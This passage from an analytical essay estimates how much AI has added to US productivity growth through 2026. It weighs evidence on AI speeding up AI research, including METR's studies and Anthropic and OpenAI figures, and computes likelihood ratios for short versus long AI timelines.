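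If half of the saving is lost to rest, checking and work of little value, the full-year figure falls to between 0.18 and 0.36 points. The half is a guess, but the Danish survey allows a rough check. According to The Economist, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, three years after ChatGPT came out. If each of them saved 3% of their time, as in Denmark, the total saving would be 1.2%, or 0.4 points a year over those three years. Losing half of that leaves 0.2 points, which is within that range. The two calculations are far from independent, since both rely on people's reports of their own use, but a fivefold difference between them would have cast doubt on the estimate.

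### A best range for 2025 and 2026

The table gives the annual AI contribution implied by each source, in percentage points, and whether that estimate is more likely to be too high or too low.

| Source | Period | Implied contribution per year | Probable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carollo and colleagues | To mid-2026 | "Small", with no figure | Unclear |
| Furman | To autumn 2026 | Small and debatable, with no figure | Unclear |
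| St. Louis Fed, information sector only | Year to mid-2026 | At most 0.4 | Too high |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 2023–2025 | 0.1 | Too low |
| Baslandze and colleagues | 2025 | 0.6 | Too high |
| Humlum and Vestergaard's 3% time saving, applied to US users | 2023–2025 | 0.4 | Too high |
| The Economist | Year to mid-2025 | 0.25 to 0.5 | Slightly too high |

About 0.25 points seems a sensible central estimate for 2025. It is near the middle of the discounted range calculated from hours of use. It also matches the executives' estimate of 0.1 once we allow for gains too small for them to notice, and it is less than half of the 0.6 estimate, which includes customers won from rivals.

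The figure for 2026 is probably higher, though the evidence for that year is thinner. More people are using AI, the models are much better, and US executives expected gains of 0.75 points a year from 2026 to 2028. But they may have expected most of those gains near the end of that period, and executives are often optimistic about projects they have just approved. Discounting their forecast by about half for these reasons gives 0.35 points for 2026. The average for the two years is then 0.3 points, or about a seventh of measured productivity growth.

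The lower limit of 0.1 applies if the executives who reported almost no effect were right and little changed in 2026. Zero is hard to believe, because it would mean the time tens of millions of people save each week has produced nothing of value, or that losses elsewhere have exactly offset the gains.

The upper limit of 0.7 points comes partly from the undiscounted calculation for hours of use, but total growth also limits it. Labor productivity grew by about 2.1% in 2025 and again in the latest four quarters. If AI supplied 0.7 points of that, growth from everything else was 1.4%, slightly less than in the sluggish 2010s. If AI had supplied the 1.8 points that financial executives expected for 2026, everything else would have added only 0.3. AI could have contributed more than 0.7 points if something else had gone badly wrong in the same year, but nobody has offered a convincing explanation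 for such weakness in the rest of the economy.

The earlier expected contributions were averages for 2023 to 2026, so comparing them with this estimate also requires a figure for 2023 and 2024. The share of hours involving generative AI rose from almost nothing to 4.1% by late 2024. Multiplying that share by 15% to 30%, halving the result and spreading it over two years gives 0.15 to 0.3 points a year, while the executives' answers suggest 0.1. Using 0.15 a year for 2023 and 2024 and 0.3 a year for 2025 and 2026 gives a four-year average of a little over 0.2 points, with a plausible range of about 0.1 to 0.5. The central expected contributions were 0.2 points for a long timeline, 0.3 for late diffusion and 1.0 for early diffusion.

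## Measured productivity of software developers and AI researchers

Short-timeline forecasters rarely gave a figure for national productivity, but they did give one for AI research. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's AI research goes 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 as it would without AI's help. Early in 2026 that looked too optimistic, but by November there was some evidence that the real figure was at least as high.

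Productivity gains of this kind would barely show up in national statistics. If 10,000 AI researchers each did the work of ten people, the gain would be equivalent to adding 90,000 workers, or less than 0.1% of the US workforce.

### The forecast for research uplift

In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) define an uplift of 5 as a company's researchers making as much progress in one week with AI as they would in five weeks without any AI newer than 2024. Only better algorithms and data count as progress, so buying more chips doesn't raise uplift.

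The forecast uplift rises from 1.9 at the end of 2026 to 5 in March 2027, when AI is forecast to do all the coding that the best human engineer can. It then reaches 25 in August, 250 in November and 2,000 in December. The 2026 figure therefore tests only the slow early part of the forecast, because research could be going twice as fast in December 2026 and still only twice as fast in 2030.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expected an AI that sped up coding about 100-fold to speed up research only fivefold, because researchers also have to run experiments, which need computing power. If a project took four days of coding and six days of waiting for results and thinking about them, instantaneous coding would cut it from ten days to six, a speedup of only 1.7-fold.

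They thought researchers would exceed this by reorganizing their work once code took little effort to write. A company could give all its chips to its most valuable project for a while, which they guessed would contribute a factor of 1.5 to 3. It could also run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), lose fewer of them to bugs (1.2 to 2) and test more things in each one (1.1 to 1.5). But copies of a single AI might share blind spots (0.8 to 1). Multiplying the factors gave about 5.8, which they lowered to 5.

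A standard economic formula gives a similar discount. If labor and computing power matter equally to research, and computing power is fixed, then:

speedup in algorithms = √(speedup in labor)

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a formula in which researchers who get four times as much done improve algorithms only twice as fast. It also points out that AI's overall progress depends partly on the size of training runs, which better algorithms don't change. Kokotajlo and Lifland attributed about half of progress to training runs. On that assumption, if algorithms improve 1.9 times as fast, overall progress is about 1.45 times as fast.

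### METR's trials of coding tools

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran the best-known experiment on whether AI makes programmers faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues published it in July 2025 as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, averaging about two hours each, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use.

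The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The developers in the trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now outdated, and they knew their own projects so well that they had little to learn from an assistant. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data suggesting that more recent models do speed developers up materially.

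METR also concluded that trials like this had become unreliable. Developers can bias the results by choosing which tasks to submit. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but makes no difference to the rest. If she submits only the tasks where AI doesn't help, because she refuses to do the others without it, the trial will show no gain even though AI saves her a quarter of her time.

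### How the forecasters revised their starting point

By February 2026 the AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025. It thought uplift at the end of 2025 was about the level it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario, roughly eight months earlier.

METR's trial is an obvious candidate for the cause of the revision, because it measured the tools of early 2025 and the project's grading post cites it first when discussing evidence on uplift. However, the post doesn't attribute the revision to the trial. The trial's developers weren't AI researchers, who write a lot of short-lived code for experiments. An assistant may help more with that code than with a mature project, so the trial may understate uplift in AI research. Taken literally, the trial's result would put coding uplift at 1 / 1.19, or 0.84, which would mean that AI was slowing research down.

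In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their timelines after coding progressed faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to forecast that date by extrapolating coding uplift itself. They estimate how long uplift minus one takes to double. If uplift is 3 and the doubling time is six months, uplift reaches 5 in six months and 9 in a year.

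This makes their forecasts easier to test, but also more sensitive to errors in measuring how much AI speeds up work. Developers in METR's trial, for example, thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

### Code, releases and downloads

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise.

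That is far better than a 19% slowdown, but pull requests measure activity, and a developer told to double her output can split one change into two. The steady share of reversions suggests that the extra code wasn't broken, but working code isn't necessarily useful to customers. Passing automated tests doesn't show that code is useful either. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

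Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

Both studies cover ordinary software, while the forecast of 1.9 was for research at the leading AI company, so neither tests it directly. An AI company can nearly always use another improvement to its models, even if a business that sells accounting software may have no use for twice as many releases. The gap between 2.8 and 1.3 is still a good reason not to treat an AI company's code output as a measure of its research.

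### Self-reports and company figures

Anthropic's technical staff have given steeply rising estimates of their own speedup. A survey cited by the AI Futures Project in February 2026 had a median estimate of 2x for coding. METR (2026) cites a self-reported speedup of about 4x from the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview. By November, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting about 12x.

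If these figures applied to everything researchers do, the square-root formula would convert them to research uplifts of about 1.4, 2 and 3.5. The first estimate is too high because that survey asked only about coding. The last is well above the forecast for the end of 2026.

The developers in METR's trial overestimated their own speed by a factor of about 1.5 (119 / 80). Correcting Anthropic's latest figure by the same factor would lower it from 12 to 8, and lower research uplift from 3.5 to 2.8. But nobody knows whether people misjudge a twelvefold speedup by the same factor as a small slowdown.

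Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic implies that individual researchers get more than twice as much done. A simple version of such a calculation raises 8 to the power of coding's share of the job, which gives 2 if coding is a third of the job and about 1.5 if it is a fifth. Both calculations assume that eight times as much code means eight times as much useful coding, which the study of software releases gives reason to doubt.

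OpenAI publishes more figures, and most of them measure activity. In September it reported that its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its human researchers. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) notes that this measures running time rather than discoveries or better models. An agent that failed for eight hours would count as a full workday. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with such numbers.

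OpenAI's November figures come closer to measuring output. In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

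*AI 2027* did not forecast this success rate, so any comparison requires an assumption about how much of a researcher's job such tasks make up. If they fill half of her time, completing 46% of them would free 23% of it, and she would get about 1.3 times as much done. The gain would be smaller after counting the time she spends checking the agents' work, and larger if they also did work she would never have found time for. The 46% success rate also covers only tasks that people chose to give to an agent, and they probably don't delegate the ones they expect it to fail.

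### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from a METR study, summarized in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026), that tried to measure how fast that research was improving models. A small team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

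In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They judged this to be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. If algorithms account for half of progress, this speedup implies a research uplift of about 2.4, compared with the forecast of 1.9.

In February the same group had put progress in uplift at only 17% of the scenario's pace. Everyone who wrote the November update now expects AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance to AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. The METR estimate was the biggest reason they changed their minds, so the change isn't separate evidence.

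The doubling is uncertain, however. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Treating these figures like the central estimate gives a research uplift of roughly 1.2 to 3.7, or 1.6 when other companies' models are included. The forecast of 1.9 is well within that range, but so are much lower values.

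Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had reasons to understate the result as well as to overstate it. In August it said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

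A more serious objection is that AI assistance may not be the main cause of the faster progress. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason step by step. AI agents were then too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's models didn't show a similar speedup until late 2025, and it may have come from the same reasoning training, a year later.

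METR says that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 and attributes only the current acceleration mainly to AI, but Anthropic redacted its reasons. If AI's share were 40% instead of 80%, AI alone would have made overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, and research uplift would be about 1.6, a little behind the forecast.

### Pretraining loss at OpenAI

OpenAI's models also began improving faster in 2026 by a very different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. If the loss uses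 natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text was rising by about 2% a year and is now rising by about 17% a year.

This measures research output, since a model that predicts better is a better product of research. But *AI 2027* did not forecast it, and there is no accepted way to convert it into uplift. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training, so the loss alone would not have shown it.

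That long flat stretch also makes the recent fall look steeper. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Averaged over the whole period from early 2024 to November 2026, the decline is about 0.06 a year. That is still nearly three times the earlier rate, but the later models also had more computing power, so even this average rate can't all be credited to AI assistance.

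Broader measures of ability haven't shown the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output. For now, the sevenfold acceleration in the loss figures, though larger, is weaker evidence of uplift than the estimated doubling for Anthropic.

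### Comparing the measures with the forecast

| Evidence | Kind of measure | Result | Compared with uplift of 1.9 by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, early 2025 | Output: time to finish real tasks | 19% slower | Far behind, but with obsolete tools |
| He and colleagues | Activity: pull requests | Doubled | Not comparable |
| Demirer, Musolff and Yang | Activity and output | Coding up by as much as 180%, releases up 30% | Releases far behind, but for ordinary software |
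| Anthropic staff | Self-report | 2, then 4, then 12 | At most 1.4, then about 2, then 3.5 |
| OpenAI's agents | Partly output: tasks completed | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks | No forecast to compare |
| METR's estimate for Anthropic | Output: better models | Progress about twice as fast | About 2.4, with a range of 1.2 to 3.7 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Output: better prediction | Falling seven times as fast | No accepted conversion |

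### Which way the evidence points

This record favors short timelines, and it is probably stronger evidence than economy-wide productivity, at least for forecasters who expect late diffusion. Their view implied that AI would add only about 0.1 points more to national growth than in a long-timeline world, a difference no statistical agency could detect. More than a year in advance, they published a forecast of 1.9 for research uplift. Someone who expected AI to remain a modest aid to programmers for decades would presumably have guessed much less.

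Davidson (2026), also writing about timelines in *Updates from METR report*, thinks AI is better at AI research than he had realized and is improving faster. In his view, a roughly twofold speedup without more computing power rules out the strongest claims that experiments would hold research back, though experiments could still become a limit later.

The evidence of acceleration mostly concerns well-defined tasks whose answers a computer can check. Patel doubts short timelines because of AI's limited ability to learn on the job, which such tasks hardly test. AI could double the pace of progress on benchmarks and still be unable to replace most office workers in 2035.

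The size of the acceleration also surprised people with short timelines. Before METR's estimate, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times by November 2026. The result still favors short timelines, because it would have been even more surprising in a long-timeline world. If, for example, the chance of such a speedup was 6% in short-timeline worlds and 1% in long-timeline ones, the ratio would be 6. If there was a further 4% chance, in both, that METR would report such a figure for some other reason, such as late gains from reasoning training, the ratio would fall to 10 / 5, or 2.

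A ratio of about 2 seems reasonable for the whole record. The other sources add little because several rely on the same companies and the best study of ordinary software found large gains in activity but modest gains in output.

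## Calculating the likelihood ratio

The productivity growth through 2026 that researchers can trace to AI gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.65, which lowers a 30% chance of short timelines to about 22%. Total productivity growth gives a ratio of about 0.9, which should lower the estimate only slightly.

### Christiano's update from AI revenue

In *paulfchristiano's shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread, Christiano compared slow and fast takeoff with a similar calculation, using AI companies' revenue instead of productivity. On the slow view, general AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. The fast view implies a smaller impact of unspecified size before then, so Christiano guessed a range of $10 million to $10 trillion a year and spread the probability evenly over its six orders of magnitude.

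He expected AI revenue of about $1 billion in 2023. That is two powers of ten above $10 million, so a third of the fast view's probability was already ruled out. The slow view had implied that revenue would certainly get that far, while the fast view had given it a two-thirds chance:

likelihood ratio = 1 / (2/3) = 3/2 in favor of slow takeoff

At $100 billion, two-thirds of the range would be eliminated and the ratio would be 3. The ratio was about 2.4 at the $29 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by the end of 2025.

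A commenter objected that fast takeoff makes no prediction about this revenue. He thought today's language models weren't early versions of AGI, so their sales had no bearing on what would happen once somebody built AGI. He compared this to the law of conservation of energy, which isn't considered flawed for failing to predict how quickly tritium decays. He also complained that Christiano had assigned him a probability distribution he had never endorsed.

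Christiano replied that anyone with a view about takeoff speed is also predicting that weaker AI won't transform the world first. He said he would keep judging other people's views by what they seemed to imply, even if they stated no predictions, because he was trying to find out what was true.

Christiano was right about this, but the commenter had a good point about the range. Translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry, and people had known for decades that software could do some of it, so it would have been unreasonable to expect AI revenue to stop below $1 billion. If the range starts at $1 billion instead of $10 million, reaching $1 billion is no evidence, and reaching $29 billion gives a ratio of only 1.6. The choice of range matters as much as the data, for productivity as well as revenue.

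In the same thread, Christiano made a second estimate, more relevant to timelines. He thought rapid growth in AI revenue and investment was almost certain if scaling up deep learning would soon transform the world, and had at most a 25% chance otherwise, which gives a ratio of at least 4. His probability that scaling would soon transform the world had risen from 25% to 50%, which implies a ratio of 3; a ratio of 4 would have taken it to 57%. Revenue growth can therefore be evidence for short timelines even when productivity statistics are evidence against them.

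### The formula

The calculation for productivity needs four kinds of input:

- **x**, the observed AI contribution to annual productivity growth
- **e**, the error in that observation
- **m**, the contribution expected in a given world
- **s**, the uncertainty of that expectation

Each error is a standard deviation in percentage points. If the two errors are independent and roughly normal, their variances add, and the probability density of the observation in a given world is:

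P(x | world) = exp(−(x − m)² / 2v) / √(2πv), where v = s² + e²

The likelihood of x in a given world is the height of a bell curve at x. The curve is centered on the contribution expected in that world, and it is wider when the forecast is vaguer or the data are worse. A wider curve has a lower peak, so an accurate forecast has a lower likelihood if it is vague than if it is precise.

The short-timeline density is a weighted average of its two variants, where q is the weight on late diffusion:

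P(x | short) = q × P(x | late) + (1 − q) × P(x | early)

The likelihood ratio is this figure divided by P(x | long).

### Total productivity growth

Suppose we attribute to AI all productivity growth above the 2010s rate of 1.5% a year. Productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, so x is 0.7 points. The error in x is large because growth might have sped up without AI. Combining an error of 0.7 points for the trend and random variation with 0.3 points for mismeasurement gives √(0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.76 points. The table uses round numbers for the expected contributions.

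| World | Expected contribution | Total error | Density at 0.7 | Relative to long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long timeline | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.383 | 1 |
| Short, late diffusion | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.415 | 1.08 |
| Short, early diffusion | 1.0 ± 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.393 | 1.03 |

With 70% of the weight on late diffusion, the ratio is 0.7 × 1.08 + 0.3 × 1.03, or about 1.07. This very slightly favors short timelines, raising a 30% probability to 31%.

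The 0.7 is generous because it assumes that productivity would otherwise have kept growing as slowly as in the 2010s. Averaging that 1.5% with the 2.1% since 1947 gives a baseline of 1.8%. Growth from 2023 to 2026 was 2.3%, so x, the growth above the baseline, falls to 0.5 points. The error in x is about 0.73 points, which combines 0.5 each for random variation and the underlying trend with 0.2 for revisions. The expected contributions estimated earlier were 0.2 for a long timeline, 0.3 for late diffusion and 1.0 for early diffusion, with two-thirds of the weight on late diffusion. These inputs give a likelihood ratio of 0.92, which lowers the probability of a short timeline from 30% to 28%.

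The likelihood ratio is 1.04 with the 2010s as the baseline and 0.83 with the average since 1947, so whether it is above or below 1 depends on the baseline. Neither value would justify much change in the odds.

Total growth is such weak evidence because the error is seven times the 0.1-point gap between the growth expected under late diffusion and under a long timeline. In its March 2026 release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of growth since the end of 2019 by twice that gap. Revisions to a single quarter matter much less. The half-point cut that Quartz reported for the first quarter of 2026 would move a 16-quarter average by 0.03 points.

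### Growth traced to AI

Using only the growth that researchers can trace to AI is better, because it removes most of the uncertainty about what growth would have been without AI. With the same round expectations and an observed contribution of 0.2 ± 0.2, the likelihood ratio is 0.87 for late diffusion and 0.18 for early diffusion. The average is 0.66 with weights of 70% on late diffusion and 30% on early diffusion.

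The earlier estimates give almost the same result. The traced contribution was a little over 0.2 points a year from 2023 to 2026, taken here as 0.22, with an 80% range of 0.1 to 0.5. An 80% range on a normal curve is about 2.56 standard deviations wide, so the error is 0.4 / 2.56, or 0.16. The same conversion gives the forecast errors in the table.

| World | Expected contribution (80% range) | Forecast error | Total error | Relative to long |
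|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long timeline | 0.2 (0 to 0.6) | 0.23 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Short, late diffusion | 0.3 (0 to 0.7) | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| Short, early diffusion | 1.0 (0.5 to 2.5) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The likelihood ratio is 2/3 × 0.87 + 1/3 × 0.22 ≈ 0.65. Multiplying prior odds of 30 to 70 (0.429) by this ratio gives odds of 0.279, which lowers the probability from 30% to about 22%.

Nearly all of this update comes from early diffusion. Starting from 30%, someone who had believed only in late diffusion would drop to 27%, and someone who had believed only in early diffusion would drop to 9%.

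A normal curve fits early diffusion poorly because the range extends much further above 1.0 than below it. It gives contributions below 0.5 a 26% chance, when they should have 10%. A lognormal curve, which has a longer upper tail, lowers the early-diffusion ratio from 0.22 to 0.16. But the overall ratio only falls to 0.63, so the normal curve is good enough.

Including middle timelines doesn't change the result much either. Suppose short timelines have a probability of 30%, middle ones 40% and long ones 30%, and the observed contribution is 0.9 times as probable under middle timelines as under long ones. The probability of short timelines then falls from 30% to 23%.

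### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one input at a time, using growth traced to AI.

| Change | Likelihood ratio | A 30% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 22% |
| All weight on late diffusion | 0.87 | 27% |
| Four-fifths on late diffusion | 0.74 | 24% |
| Half on late diffusion | 0.54 | 19% |
| All weight on early diffusion | 0.22 | 9% |
| Late diffusion expected 0.2 | 0.67 | 22% |
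| Late diffusion expected 0.5 | 0.48 | 17% |
| Early diffusion expected 0.7 | 0.68 | 22% |
| Early diffusion expected 1.5 | 0.61 | 21% |
| Long timeline expected 0.1 | 0.71 | 23% |
| Long timeline expected 0.4 | 0.80 | 25% |
| Long-timeline forecast error of 0.1 | 0.43 | 16% |
| Traced contribution of 0.1 | 0.59 | 20% |
| Traced contribution of 0.5 | 1.03 | 31% |

The likelihood ratio depends most on the weight given to early diffusion. Raising that weight from zero to 100% lowers the ratio from 0.87 to 0.22. People who disagree about the productivity record usually disagree about this weight, whether or not they realize it. With the round inputs, the ratio similarly falls from 0.52 under equal weights to 0.18 with all the weight on early diffusion.

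The likelihood ratio is nearly the same whether the boom expected under early diffusion is 0.7 points or 1.5 points, because both predictions clearly failed.

The ratio is more sensitive to what late diffusion predicted. If a forecaster in 2023 would have expected AI to add 0.5 points a year by now, the ratio falls to 0.48. It falls to 0.43 if people with long timelines had been confident that AI's contribution would be very close to 0.2, because they would then deserve more credit for being right. The tenfold gap between economists' forecasts suggests few of them were that confident.

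If the traced contribution were 0.5 instead of 0.22, the calculation would yield no evidence against short timelines. But the calculation already includes an error for the 0.22 estimate, so moving the ratio closer to 1 because the estimate is uncertain would count that uncertainty twice. The estimate should be raised to 0.5 only if there is some reason to think that the studies are biased downward, for example because they leave out the hours that AI agents work alone.

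Changing two inputs at once widens the range of ratios. Equal weights and a late-diffusion forecast of 0.5 give a ratio of 0.41, while a four-fifths weight on late diffusion and a traced contribution of 0.5 give 1.13. Someone who starts with a probability of 30% could therefore reasonably end up anywhere from 15% to 33%, though most combinations give a result below 30%.

### A check against economists' forecasts

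The survey by Karger and colleagues allows a rough check that doesn't rely on any of these expected contributions. For 2025 to 2029, the median economist expected GDP growth of 2.0% a year with slow AI progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. The average of the slow and moderate forecasts, weighted by the probabilities economists gave those scenarios, is about 2.3%.

The economists were very unsure of all these figures. The standard deviation of their pooled forecasts was 1.98 points for growth under rapid progress and 1.36 under slow or moderate progress. Differences between the scenarios accounted for only about 5% of the total variance in growth. The rest came from uncertainty and disagreement about growth within each scenario.

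If growth over the five years turned out to be exactly 2.3%, the likelihood ratio of rapid to slower progress would be 0.61. That is close to 0.65, but reaching 0.61 would take five full years of ordinary growth. By this measure, the two years so far should count for less.

The comparison is loose, because the rapid scenario requires capable robots as well as AI that can do cognitive work, and many worlds with moderate progress would have neither short nor long timelines. The survey also somewhat supports the effect size assumed earlier. Economists expected TFP to grow by 2.0% a year with rapid progress, against 1.2% in their overall forecast. Raising TFP growth by 0.8 points eventually raises labor productivity growth by about 1.3 points (0.8 ÷ 0.6), close to the 1.4 inferred from their forecasts of GDP and the labor force.

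### Errors that distort the ratio

Likelihood ratios from separate studies can be multiplied together only if the studies are independent evidence. The seven sources that contributed to the estimate of AI's effect largely describe the same thing. For example, the St. Louis Fed reported fast growth in the information sector, which is already part of the national total. The Federal Reserve Board paper by Carollo and colleagues is mainly a review, so counting it separately would count other people's findings twice. If each of the seven had a ratio of 0.65, multiplying them would give 0.05 and wrongly reduce a 30% chance of short timelines to 2%.

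AI researchers are far too few to affect national productivity, so it is reasonable to multiply the 0.65 by the ratio of about 2 from the evidence on AI research uplift, giving 1.3. That would raise a 30% chance to about 36%.

The J-curve, in which unmeasured spending on reorganization hides early gains, would apply under long timelines as well as short ones. Firms don't know whether timelines are short or long, and by 2026 they would have done much the same amount of reorganizing in either case. If the J-curve hid 0.25 percentage points of growth a year in both cases, the likelihood ratio for total growth would rise from 0.92 to 1.02. People tend to apply it only to short timelines, to excuse disappointing growth, but this lowers the ratio to 0.85 and weakens their case, because late diffusion would then predict almost no measured gain, which is further from the 0.5 points observed.

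Fitting predictions to the data is harder to avoid. A believer in short timelines who now puts 95% of the weight on late diffusion gets a ratio of 0.84, while a critic who insists that short timelines always meant an early boom gets 0.22. The late-diffusion forecast of 0.3 used here has the same problem, because it relies partly on the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, who made all of them match the AI use measured in mid-2026. This probably pulls the forecast toward what happened and the ratio toward 1. The row with a forecast of 0.5 shows roughly how much this could change the ratio.

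Finally, an effect that a study fails to detect may still be above zero. If a study finds that AI added 0.2 points to growth, with a margin of error of 0.6 points either way, its standard error is about 0.3 and the likelihood ratio is 0.70. Someone who read only the headline and entered the result as exactly zero, with no error, would get 0.51. Carollo and colleagues found only small effects so far, but they think it likely that AI's effects on productivity will eventually be large and persistent.

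### What growth in 2027 and 2028 would show

New data will be more informative because the two views' forecasts start to differ. If timelines are long, AI's contribution should stay near the 0.35 points estimated for 2026, or rise a little as more firms adopt it. A reasonable forecast for 2027–2028 is 0.4 ± 0.3 points.

In a short-timeline world, AI's contribution should grow quickly. If it doubled each year from 0.35 points, it would average about 1.05 points over the two years. The economists' survey suggests about 1.4 points, whether the contribution is constant from 2025 to 2029 or doubles every year. A fair forecast is 1.2 ± 1.0 points. One curve is enough for both short-timeline variants, because the record so far has reduced the early-diffusion variant's share of the short-timeline probability from a third to about a ninth.

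Without AI, productivity might grow by about 2.0% a year. This is roughly midway between the earlier baseline of 1.8% and the 2.1% left after subtracting AI's estimated contribution from recent growth. A two-year average is noisier than a four-year one. Random variation adds an error of 0.7 points, uncertainty about the trend adds 0.4, and data revisions add 0.3. Treated as independent, these errors combine to 0.86 points.

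The table shows the ratio from the new data alone. The last column starts from the 22% reached above.

| Average productivity growth, 2027–2028 | Likelihood ratio | A 22% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 0.49 | 12% |
| 2.1% | 0.52 | 13% |
| 3.0% | 0.85 | 19% |
| 3.5% | 1.4 | 28% |
| 4.1% | 3 | 46% |

Productivity growth would have to average at least 4.1% a year for the ratio to reach 3, well above the nearly 3% a year of the Internet boom. Even then, it would be worth checking whether the economy was recovering from a recession, because a recovery can produce a couple of very good years without AI.

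The ratio has a minimum of 0.49, at growth of about 1.7%, so no growth rate would bring it below 1/3. At lower growth rates the ratio rises again, because very weak growth would suggest that something unrelated to AI had gone wrong, which could happen in either world. The forecasts collected by Karger and colleagues also give a ratio that stays above 1/3, with a minimum of about 0.55. GDP growth would need to average about 4.9% over 2025–2029 for that ratio to reach 3 in favor of rapid progress.

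Only measurements of growth traced to AI could provide strong enough evidence to count against short timelines by a factor of three, which would lower their probability from 22% to about 9%. If researchers could measure AI's contribution to growth in 2027–2028 with an error of 0.3 percentage points, a result of 0.5 points or less would give a likelihood ratio of about 1/3 or lower, and a result of 1.25 points or more would give a ratio of at least 3.

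This test assumes that short timelines imply a noticeable rise by 2028, and some people who expect late diffusion may disagree. If they expect only 0.6 ± 0.6 points, because firms will take until after 2030 to absorb what AI can do, a contribution that stayed at 0.35 would give a ratio of 0.59 instead of 0.29. They can fairly use the 0.59 ratio if they make that forecast now. The full figures for 2028 won't be available until early 2029, less than two years before the short-timeline deadline.
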